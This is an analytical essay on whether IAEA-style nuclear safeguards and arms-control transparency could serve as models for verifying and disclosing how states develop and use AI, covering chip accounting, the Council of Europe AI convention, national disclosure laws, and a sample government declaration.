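IAEA members still get nuclear technology, material and training through the agency's technical cooperation programme, as long as they stay in good standing and meet their safeguards obligations, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). Trade adds some pressure to accept safeguards, because four of the five treaties that ban nuclear weapons from a region make safeguards a condition of supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic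 Energy Agency* (2025). The South Pacific treaty applies the condition even to supplies for nuclear-armed states.

Governments would be interested in a similar bargain over AI, since they put help with skills and infrastructure first in their submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue. But the bargain would be weaker, because anyone can now download a capable model or pay for a subscription, whereas a country that wanted a reactor in 1960 had very few sellers to choose from. The leading powers would have to offer something scarcer, such as chips or early access to frontier models. Help can also backfire, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

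### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with the state declaring the design of each nuclear plant to the IAEA, including its layout, the form, quantity and flow of nuclear material, and how the operator accounts for it. For a new plant, the state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Inspectors check that the building matches the drawings and use the design to choose where to measure.

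The operator then accounts for its material much as a shop does for its stock. At the end of each period the inspectors look at the difference:

unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A hypothetical plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,950 kg. It should have 350 kg left but finds only 345 kg. The missing 5 kg may have been stolen, or the difference may be a measurement error, because plutonium in pipes and tanks is hard to measure. If the plant can measure its yearly flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, far more than the amount missing.

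Seals and cameras help fill this gap. Inspectors seal a container after checking it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements between visits. If either fails, the IAEA loses what it calls continuity of knowledge, as it has in Iran, and may have to count the material again.

On their visits, inspectors compare the books with the operator's reports, count items and measure some of them. They don't have to measure every item. If a store holds 1,000 items and the operator has replaced 20 with dummies, an inspector who tests 34 at random has about an even chance of finding at least one dummy. The IAEA sets the number of tests according to how certain it wants to be. It reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

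Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with small cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium scatters microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, and their composition can reveal activities that a plant's owner never declared.

### How much is enough for a bomb?

An inspectorate needs to know how large a loss it must be able to detect. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The *Safeguards Glossary* lists these amounts with estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

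| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

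The IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. These estimates determine how often inspectors visit, since yearly visits would be far too infrequent for plutonium metal.

When inspectors meet their goal at a plant, they can conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more during the accounting period, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate material ready for weapons. Smaller amounts could still be missing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* stresses that a significant quantity, which people often assume is the minimum for a bomb, includes an allowance for losses during manufacture, so a skilled designer might need less. A state could also take 7 kg of plutonium from each of two plants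 and have 14 kg without reaching the threshold at either.

### From single plants to whole states

Counting at declared plants also does not reveal undeclared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which a state gives more information and lets inspectors into more places. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls such protocols indispensable for assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

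The agency now evaluates each state as a whole, roughly once a year. Its analysts draw on what the state has declared, what inspectors have found, and any other information they can get, from trade records to scientific papers. They work out the routes by which the state could technically obtain one significant quantity. One route is to take used fuel from a declared store, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The analysts look for ways to detect each step of these routes, without trying to judge whether the state wants to follow them.

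The IAEA's statute requires inspectors who find a breach to report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA has no force of its own to make the state comply.

Most years have no report of this kind. The table gives the conclusions for 2024, using the breakdown published by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

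| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 137 | For 75, all nuclear material was in peaceful use; for 61, declared material was; for one, no conclusion |
| Comprehensive, without it | 45 | For 31, declared material was in peaceful use; for 14, no conclusion |
| Specific items only (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered were in peaceful use |
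| Voluntary (US, Russia, China, France, Britain) | 5 | Material at ten selected plants was in peaceful use, or had left safeguards as the agreements allow |

After almost seven decades, the IAEA could give its strongest assurance for 75 of 190 states. The number was the same for 2025. The 15 states without any conclusion have an old exemption for countries with very little nuclear material, which the Board decided to tighten in 2005. An AI treaty might well exempt countries with few chips, in which case some of them would probably still be using the first version of the exemption twenty years later.

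### Plutonium, chips and files

An AI inspectorate would have to choose what to count: the chips, the model weights, the training data or the knowledge of how to put them together.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights | Training data | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable? | By weight, with some error | Yes, one by one | A file, yes; its copies, no | By size, which means little | No |
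| Copyable? | No | Only in a few very advanced factories | Yes, almost free | Yes, almost free | Yes, by teaching, publishing or hiring |
| Easy to hide? | Hard, because it leaves traces | Small numbers, yes; large clusters, no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to move? | Dangerous and conspicuous | By ordinary freight; users can also rent them from abroad | Over a network | Over a network | As easily as people or papers |
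| Main owners | States and closely regulated utilities | Companies | Companies, then everyone once published | Companies, publishers, the public | Researchers and their employers |
| Civilian share | Most reactor fuel, but little highly enriched uranium | Most | Most | Most | Most |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, and they are easier to count than plutonium. An inspector can count them exactly and record their serial numbers, which avoids the kind of 80 kg uncertainty found at the imaginary plant.

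Chips work less well as a measure of danger. Suppose the significant quantity of compute is whatever can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, within 90 days. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds, so 130 chips would be enough at full speed. Real training runs achieve less than half of that speed, so about 300 would be needed. They would cost a little over $9 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and would draw a few hundred kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket.

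An inspectorate could perhaps work with a threshold of 300 chips, but that number would fall. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as they were fifty years ago, and the IAEA has kept its figure. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, 300 chips become 100 after one year and about four after four years. Nobody could keep track of every group of four chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would slow this fall by banning some training research, but IAEA safeguards have no equivalent to that ban.

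Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium, since some material will be missing, but it can't detect the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model with 500 billion weights would take up about a terabyte. It would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, or could be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes.

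Unlike nuclear fuel, an AI model can also be switched to a new use with no conversion time. Reactor fuel contains a few per cent of uranium-235 and a weapon about 90%, so a state that diverts fuel still has months of detectable work to do. A model that summarises insurance claims can be sorting intelligence reports the same day, often without retraining. For a treaty on how states use AI, this is probably the difference that most weakens the comparison, because inspectors could verify everything about the chips and the model and still not know what the model is used for.

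Ownership is a lesser difference, though an awkward one. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then compel their utilities to cooperate. Rafael Grossi, its director general, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that it was very important to work with the leading AI companies, just as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state-owned nuclear corporation. But the leading American AI developers are private companies, and the US government would need legislation before it could promise foreign inspectors access to their buildings.

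### The quarrel over the analogy

The best-known case against the comparison is *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by the British institute Chatham House. Nuclear weapons need particular materials that leave measurable traces, and physical control of those materials stops a country from making the weapons. AI is general-purpose software designed for mass use, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis accept that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment, but conclude that IAEA-style methods would not work.

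They also object to the fear behind the comparison. Hiroshima had shown what nuclear weapons do, but in 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They thought talk of one was distracting from harm to minorities and poorer countries. Instead of an IAEA, they suggest phased releases with audits, like those the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines, and an international agency closer to the UN's climate panel. The UN has since created such a panel for AI, but there is still no international equivalent of the medicines regulator, which would need much the same power over companies as an inspectorate.

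Defenders of the analogy reply that AI has bottlenecks too. Knowledge of how to build a bomb has been spreading since the 1940s, and the IAEA never tried to track it. Safeguards work because that knowledge is useless without nuclear material. Chips could play the same role in AI, because few companies and countries make them or own them in large numbers. Unlike plutonium, which keeps for millennia, chips go out of date within several years, so a secret stockpile would lose much of its value.

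Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) appeal more broadly to precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, pointing out that the world has governed dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

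The analogy is reasonable for the making of frontier models, at least while they need so much compute, because chip supply is concentrated and a very large training run is hard to do without a large data centre. Afina and Lewis's argument against it is strong once a model exists, and stronger still when anyone can download it. Someone misusing AI could work from an ordinary office, as RSIS notes, and a government ministry could do the same.

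The IAEA's head is closer to the sceptics. In the same interview, Grossi said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, and asked how anyone could put Russian, Chinese and American algorithms in one sack and pretend to manage them. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control.

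### Borrowing the methods without the agency

In a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" is a good idea. She rates the tools by how hard they would be to build, whether they need several governments, who would want them and how soon they could start, and discusses three in detail.

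The most feasible part of the IAEA's work to copy for AI is its database of public information. The IAEA has software that searches twice a day for news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity, and labels each item by country and plant. Analysts correct the labels, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version could gather model announcements, patents and shipping records for chips, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

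Some states voluntarily tell the IAEA about uranium exports that they have no duty to report, or send figures quarterly instead of yearly. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks they could add incidents, cases of misuse and results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Companies might agree to this to avoid stricter laws.

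Krawec gives the lowest rating to a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. The inventory is modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants submit. She rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The rating therefore reflects the lack of such a body more than any difficulty in counting chips. Krawec does not use it to argue against creating one, which would be circular.

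Her more general lesson is to check the sources against one another. A false declaration is fairly easy to write but harder to reconcile with shipping records, satellite pictures and what an inspector sees on site. The two easier tools can't provide this check on their own because they depend on what governments and companies make public. The uses of AI that worry other states most, in armies and intelligence services, are seldom disclosed.

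### Light rules for the strongest

The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT appear in the table of conclusions with ten plants between them. Under their "voluntary offer" agreements, each state offers some civilian plants, the IAEA selects a few to inspect, and the state can take material out again. In its glossary, the IAEA tells analysts to consider that a state might do so without notice. Britain's version of the Additional Protocol, published by the UK government (2018), mainly requires Britain to report work linked to countries without nuclear weapons, so inspectors in Britain are largely there to learn about other countries' programmes.

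This makes some sense for a treaty meant to stop the spread of weapons that the five already had, but it would make much less sense for AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest machines. If they joined an AI agency on similar terms, its compulsory inspections would cover only the countries with the other 10%, and would miss the models that the proposals are meant to address.

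The leading powers might welcome such an agency because it would monitor other countries. Those countries have less reason to want it. Non-nuclear states accepted unequal rules partly because they feared that their neighbours would build a bomb, and they got a promise of disarmament in return. India, Israel and Pakistan rejected those rules and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country with no frontier developers might still accept a similar deal to get chips, but it would learn nothing about how the American or Chinese armed forces use AI.

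Great powers have accepted stricter inspection elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no country special status, and the United States and Russia both declared large stockpiles and destroyed them under international supervision. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. An AI treaty could make inspections reciprocal in the same way. But in both cases the governments had decided they could do without the weapons, and neither the United States nor China has decided that about frontier AI.

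## What would a treaty on AI use require states to disclose?

A government that refuses to limit its AI might still agree to tell others how it uses the technology. No state or research group seems to have published a draft treaty devoted to transparency about AI use, and the closest existing texts each cover only part of the subject.

In January 2021 Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, helped launch an initiative for a worldwide accord on responsible AI use by governments and businesses, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Annoucement of the Artificial Intelligence International Accord Initiative* (2021). The initiative began as a broad conversation about values. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far more specific, but it is mainly about training and chips. It provides for checks on what particular chips are running, but only to tell permitted activities from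 prohibited ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the major powers tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. These disclosures are meant to show whether a rival is close to building something catastrophic, so they would reveal little about how a police force or a tax office uses AI.

### Four kinds of use

The treaty's drafters would have to decide what states must disclose and to whom. The public, the other parties to the treaty and a confidential inspectorate could each receive different information. The table shows one plausible way to divide it.

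| Kind of use | To the public | To the other parties | To a confidential inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration and policing | Purpose, operator, scale and human oversight of each system | Totals by sector; foreign suppliers | Scoring rules; full test results |
| Military and intelligence | General policy; uses the state rules out | Methods of legal review; broad types of system in service; serious accidents | Records of selected systems, if states ever agreed to it |
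| AI companies' internal use | Safety rules for unreleased models | Summaries of what the best internal models can do and how much AI research they carry out | Test results; compute assigned to AI research |
| Commercial services | Notice to users; labels on AI-made content; permitted uses | Sales to foreign armies and police forces | Patterns of serious misuse |

Public administration is the easiest place to start because some governments already publish lists of their AI uses. American federal agencies compile one every year, and the 2024 edition had more than 1,700 entries. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not list their uses individually. Disclosure is harder for policing than for the rest of the civil service, since a detailed entry could help suspects avoid detection.

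Governments have so far agreed only to voluntary measures on military use of AI. The 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in A Coruña, Spain. Its declaration, REAIM (2026), invites states to share their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for reviewing whether a weapon is lawful. It also suggests exploring visits to facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. The sharing and the visits are subject to national security considerations, and a state could do everything on the list without mentioning a single system. About a third of the countries at the summit endorsed the declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

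Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, connects the deadlock over military AI to a perception that states must trade security against ethics and law. Some declarations would reduce a state's security very little. For example, a state could announce that it never lets AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which would reveal nothing to an enemy about its equipment. States also don't have to agree on what "military AI" means before they start. At a May 2024 workshop for diplomats held by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), participants noted that states had worked out confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon (UNIDIR, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

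Disclosure of individual operations is much more ambitious. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that a state give notice when it has reviewed certain offensive AI operations that could harm civilians. The notice would confirm that the internal review took place and state its conclusion on proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm was acceptable in relation to the aim. The classified evidence would stay secret, and defensive tools would be exempt. The paper acknowledges a serious loophole. The duty arises only when the state makes a particular finding, so an executive can avoid it by never making the finding. Requiring notice when officials authorise the operation would help, as would a Canadian practice of making officials give reasons whenever they invoke an exclusion.

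A treaty should cover how AI companies use their own models internally, because a model can do important work, including research on its successor, months before anyone outside the company sees it. A government would have to collect this information from its companies before passing any of it on. The companies would worry about trade secrets, and the government would worry about revealing their progress to a rival. Other states could therefore expect no more than summaries, at least at first.

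No inspectorate could read a declaration for every commercial service that uses AI, and other governments would have no reason to want one for a shop's chatbot. For these services, a state's main job would be to pass a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they use AI, and to report sales that matter to other countries, such as a surveillance system sold to a foreign police force.

### The Council of Europe convention

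The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, requires the following of each party:

- Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk.
- Article 14 calls for documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights, and of how people use them. Authorised bodies receive it, and so do affected people where appropriate. It must be enough for them to contest a decision.
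- Under Article 15, the party must seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Under Article 24, the party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

An explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, gives examples of what transparency might include: a system's purpose, its known limitations, the data behind it, and how far it automates important decisions. Parties may balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and national security.

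A state owes most of these duties to its own residents. The report under Article 24 describes what the state has done to apply the convention, so a government could probably comply by listing its laws, without naming any AI system. But the conference sets the report's format and could ask for more. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, called the compliance mechanism vague and noted that it had no strict enforcement criteria.

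The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" and formally declare how. A party can apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

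The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out. It does cover ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. For instance, it covers a camera network that detectives use to investigate burglaries, but it may not cover the same network when a counter-intelligence service uses it.

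Research on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt unless testing could interfere with rights. A company whose staff use an unreleased model every day could claim this exemption, though the text does not settle whether such internal work counts as use. The parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research. The convention has no provisions specifically for frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight jurisdictions in its sample had negotiated or signed the convention, and that doing so gave them no duty directed at general-purpose models.

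Hickok and Shattuck (2024), in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the United States was reportedly pushing for the private-sector carve-out during the negotiations, and that more than a hundred European civil society groups opposed blanket exceptions. They wanted a comprehensive treaty that let reluctant countries take specific exceptions when they ratified it, because narrowing the text itself would lower the standard for everyone. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly later urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies.

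Wade Hoxtell's study of the negotiations, GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), also concludes that the exemptions will probably weaken the convention, but it finds that the compromises made the treaty more accessible to countries worldwide and easier to adapt. As of 23 October 2026, that accessibility had attracted 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China or India. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

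The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three member states. Until then, the convention does not require anyone to report.

Once it is in force, the convention could be a base for stronger rules. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the conference of the parties can consider additions. A protocol requiring a public register of government AI would fit fairly naturally, but one on military AI would not, because the organisation's founding statute excludes national defence from its work.

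### What existing laws make companies and governments disclose

Three laws already require some of this information, and their gaps differ.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Suppliers of AI, and many public bodies that use it | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
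| What they disclose | Notices to people dealing with AI; labels on AI-made content; a register of high-risk systems | Safety frameworks; each new model's intended uses; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Safety frameworks |
| Serious incidents | Reports to authorities, with deadlines that depend on severity | Normally within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Start | August 2026 for transparency rules; December 2027 for most high-risk duties | January 2026 | January 2027 |
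| Main gaps | Military and national security use; research before release | What customers and governments do with a model | As in California |

The EU law is the only one of the three that deals mainly with use. Public bodies will have to enter many of their high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can search. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The law also requires the Commission to publish yearly figures on police use of live facial recognition, combined across countries and without sensitive operational detail. A treaty could copy both the database, with its closed section, and the yearly figures.

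California's law is more useful for AI companies' internal use of their models. The largest developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. California may keep these summaries from the public. A treaty could ask each government to collect similar summaries and share a shortened version. However, neither American law covers the federal government's use of AI, and none of the three requires a country to report its military or intelligence uses to another country.

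### What states already declare about their weapons

Governments have long told each other about things they would rather keep secret. How many of them do so varies a great deal.

| Arrangement | What states report | Legal force | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention exchanges | Laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants | Political commitment | Under half of the parties in most years before 2020; somewhat over half since |
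| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Imports and exports of major weapons | Voluntary | About 125 states at its peak in the early 2000s; roughly 40 to 75 in most recent years |
| Vienna Document | Forces, equipment and large exercises in Europe and Central Asia | Political commitment | 57 states belong; Russia stopped supplying yearly data in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, former weapons plants and certain industrial chemicals | Treaty obligation | 193 parties, nearly all of which have filed a first declaration |

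The biological exchanges are the closest in content to a treaty on AI use, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. States fill in standard forms about their research centres, their defence programmes and any past offensive work. UNIDIR describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the bigger and more persistent problem. Others accidentally submit wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Scientific advances have also threatened to make the forms outdated. Forms on AI would become outdated faster, so a treaty should let a technical committee revise them without another round of ratification.

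Participation is highest where a treaty requires reporting. The legal obligation is unlikely to be the only reason, since the chemical convention also has a permanent staff that chases missing reports and inspects plants, and it bans weapons that most countries never wanted. Still, the arms register's record gives little reason to hope that states would report to a voluntary AI register without prompting.

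The chemical convention also keeps the paperwork manageable. For example, plants that make certain common chemicals must be declared only if they produce more than 30 tonnes a year. States can mark what they submit as confidential, and the organisation's staff then restrict who sees it. For AI use, a limit in FLOP would leave out small models, even though one could be used to decide who gets a pension. A treaty could instead require states to declare uses that affect more than a set number of people, say 100,000 a year, and add a short list of uses that they must always declare, such as selecting targets or identifying faces in public places.

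Under the Vienna Document, states must normally announce an exercise of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. The 1999 version also limited how often they could hold exercises of more than 40,000. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside Europe should draw on it for military AI. Advance notice would work for an exercise with autonomous drones, but it would work badly for a software update that gives an existing drone a new task overnight, unseen by anyone outside the unit.

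### A sample declaration

Suppose a country's border agency uses an AI model to rank visa applications. The agency handles 2.4 million applications a year, and the model flags 6% of them, or 144,000, for extra checks. The declaration might look like this, with most fields adapted from the explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and purpose | Border agency; choosing applications for extra checks | Public |
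| Scale | 2.4 million applications ranked; 144,000 flagged | Public |
| Human oversight | 40 officers decide the flagged cases; the model cannot refuse a visa | Public |
| Known limitations | Less accurate for applicants with few travel records | Public |
| Right to challenge | Applicants learn that AI ranked their file and can appeal | Public |
| Supplier | A foreign company, named | Public |
| Model version and hosting site | Exact version; address of the data centre | Confidential: inspectorate |
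| Error rates | Overall figure; breakdown by nationality | Overall figure public; breakdown confidential: other parties and inspectorate |
| Scoring factors | Weight of each factor; threshold for a flag | Confidential: inspectorate |
| Incidents | Two in the past year; causes and repairs | Number public; details confidential: inspectorate |
| Data sources | Application forms; travel records; one further source | First two public; third withheld |
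| Access by other agencies | One further agency | Identity and purpose withheld on national security grounds; review in two years |

The staffing figure makes the entry on human oversight much more informative, because the agency could write "a human makes the final decision" however little time its officers had for each case. Forty officers deciding 144,000 cases a year handle 3,600 each. Over 220 working days of seven hours, that leaves about 26 minutes per case, enough to read a file. If the same officers had to approve all 2.4 million applications, they would have about a minute and a half for each.

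The scoring factors are confidential because applicants could use them to avoid a flag. Whether to keep the breakdown of errors by nationality confidential is harder to decide. Other governments and their citizens would want to know if the model treats those citizens unfairly, but the agency may fear a diplomatic quarrel. Under the EU's rules, even the basic entries for a system like this one would go into the closed section of the database, so the sample is more open than EU law requires.

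The last row would probably cause the most argument. A foreign government may guess that the unnamed agency is an intelligence service looking for recruits or spies among the applicants. Leaving the row out would avoid raising that suspicion but would falsely imply that only border officers use the rankings. Stating that the agency's name is withheld, with a reason and a review date, is more honest and gives other parties something definite to ask about, even if they cannot check the answer.

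## Would transparency make states safer?

A government that filed declarations like the border agency's would be giving other countries information about itself, and it would want something in return. Supporters say disclosure would calm rivals, give earlier warning of accidents, protect citizens and let a country match another's restraint. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

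### Fear of a rival's programme

When a state builds up its forces to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure that this is its only aim. They build up too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Secrecy makes it worse, because planners who cannot see a rival's programme tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful.

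A similar mistake could happen with AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) says that AI research has become much more secretive, so outsiders probably have a flawed picture of it, and suggests mandatory disclosure, even if only to government officials. The Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race", while Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Overrating a rival could be dangerous because, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China tell each other early on what their systems are for and what they can do, partly so that neither mistakes a rapid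 advance for preparation for an attack.

Transparency may not make states safer if the truth is alarming. A declaration might show that a rival really is ahead, or that its defences are weak. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of nuclear policy (2012) criticised governments for taking it for granted that openness brings security, and warned that more openness could undermine deterrence or set off a build-up. An air force whose target-recognition software fails in heavy snow has good reason to hide the test results. Disclosure therefore seems most useful for broad facts, such as how many systems a state has, which can correct a wild overestimate without revealing where an enemy should strike.

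### Warnings that rivals also read

Many countries use the same AI models or methods, so a fault that one country finds is probably present in other countries' systems. Reporting the fault quickly lets the others fix it, but it also reveals to competitors how far the reporting country has progressed in AI.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also advertised the model. Public records do not show whether it changed any competitor's plans. The effect is clearer in another case, in which OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, even though the rumours had no technical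 content.

Ding models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger. After it publishes, defenders make repairs and a rival decides whether to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from publishing, so they keep quiet more often. If a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, because the laboratory publishes only when it expects the repairs to lower the risk more than the rival's response raises it. Subsidies or good publicity can change this, because laboratories may then publish for the reward even when doing so raises the overall risk.

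In Ding's numerical illustration, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings when no other kind of warning is possible, and after 8% when there is also a confidential channel to the defenders. The numbers are invented, and the model is about companies. Under a treaty, the rivals would be members, so confidential reports would have to go to an inspectorate or to the firms that can make the repairs.

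Two difficulties remain. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint safety work could improve a rival's systems, and that studying AI attacks on infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A leading state may also not want to warn others, while the country furthest behind would be the keenest to sign. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that a state that expects its lead to become lasting and decisive has little reason to give others time to respond.

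### AI turned on a state's own people

People cannot challenge a system they have never heard of. The Stimson Center's *Balancing Secrecy and Oversight* (2024), which is about American arms exports, calls transparency a prerequisite for effective oversight and accountability, and disputes the usual claims that operational security and company secrets justify secrecy. The same reasoning applies to cameras that recognise faces in a crowd, or software that decides whose benefits to investigate. This argument is about people's safety from their own government, which may be unrelated to the risk of war.

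But the burden may fall on the wrong states. In a country with a free press, a government that files a false declaration about its police risks exposure by a journalist or a court. A government that uses AI to find dissidents can declare nothing and jail anyone who contradicts it. Open societies therefore give away more if the treaty relies on reports alone. Inspections reverse this, because closed societies have more left to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that during the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage and favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

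Authoritarian governments also depend on surveillance to stay in power, so they would probably resist declaring it more strongly than they would resist declaring drones. Drafters who need China's signature might do better to leave domestic surveillance to human-rights treaties such as the Council of Europe's convention. But the agreement would then do nothing for the people with the most to fear from AI surveillance.

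### Restraint that others can see

If a state decides that its weapons will never select targets without human approval, but its rivals don't know this, they cannot match its restraint, and its own generals will ask why they should hold back alone. Starting transparency early may help, because secrecy is hard to undo. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements, countries may be unable to trust each other not to have hidden projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that even an AI project limited to the United States and its allies could reassure adversaries if monitoring showed them that it had no secret training runs.

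However, a treaty can give false reassurance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually slow to call out violations because it wants to protect the process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Inspections can also mislead. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written by specialists who test security systems for weaknesses, reports that they often find checks that look impressive and achieve little, including in nuclear safeguards.

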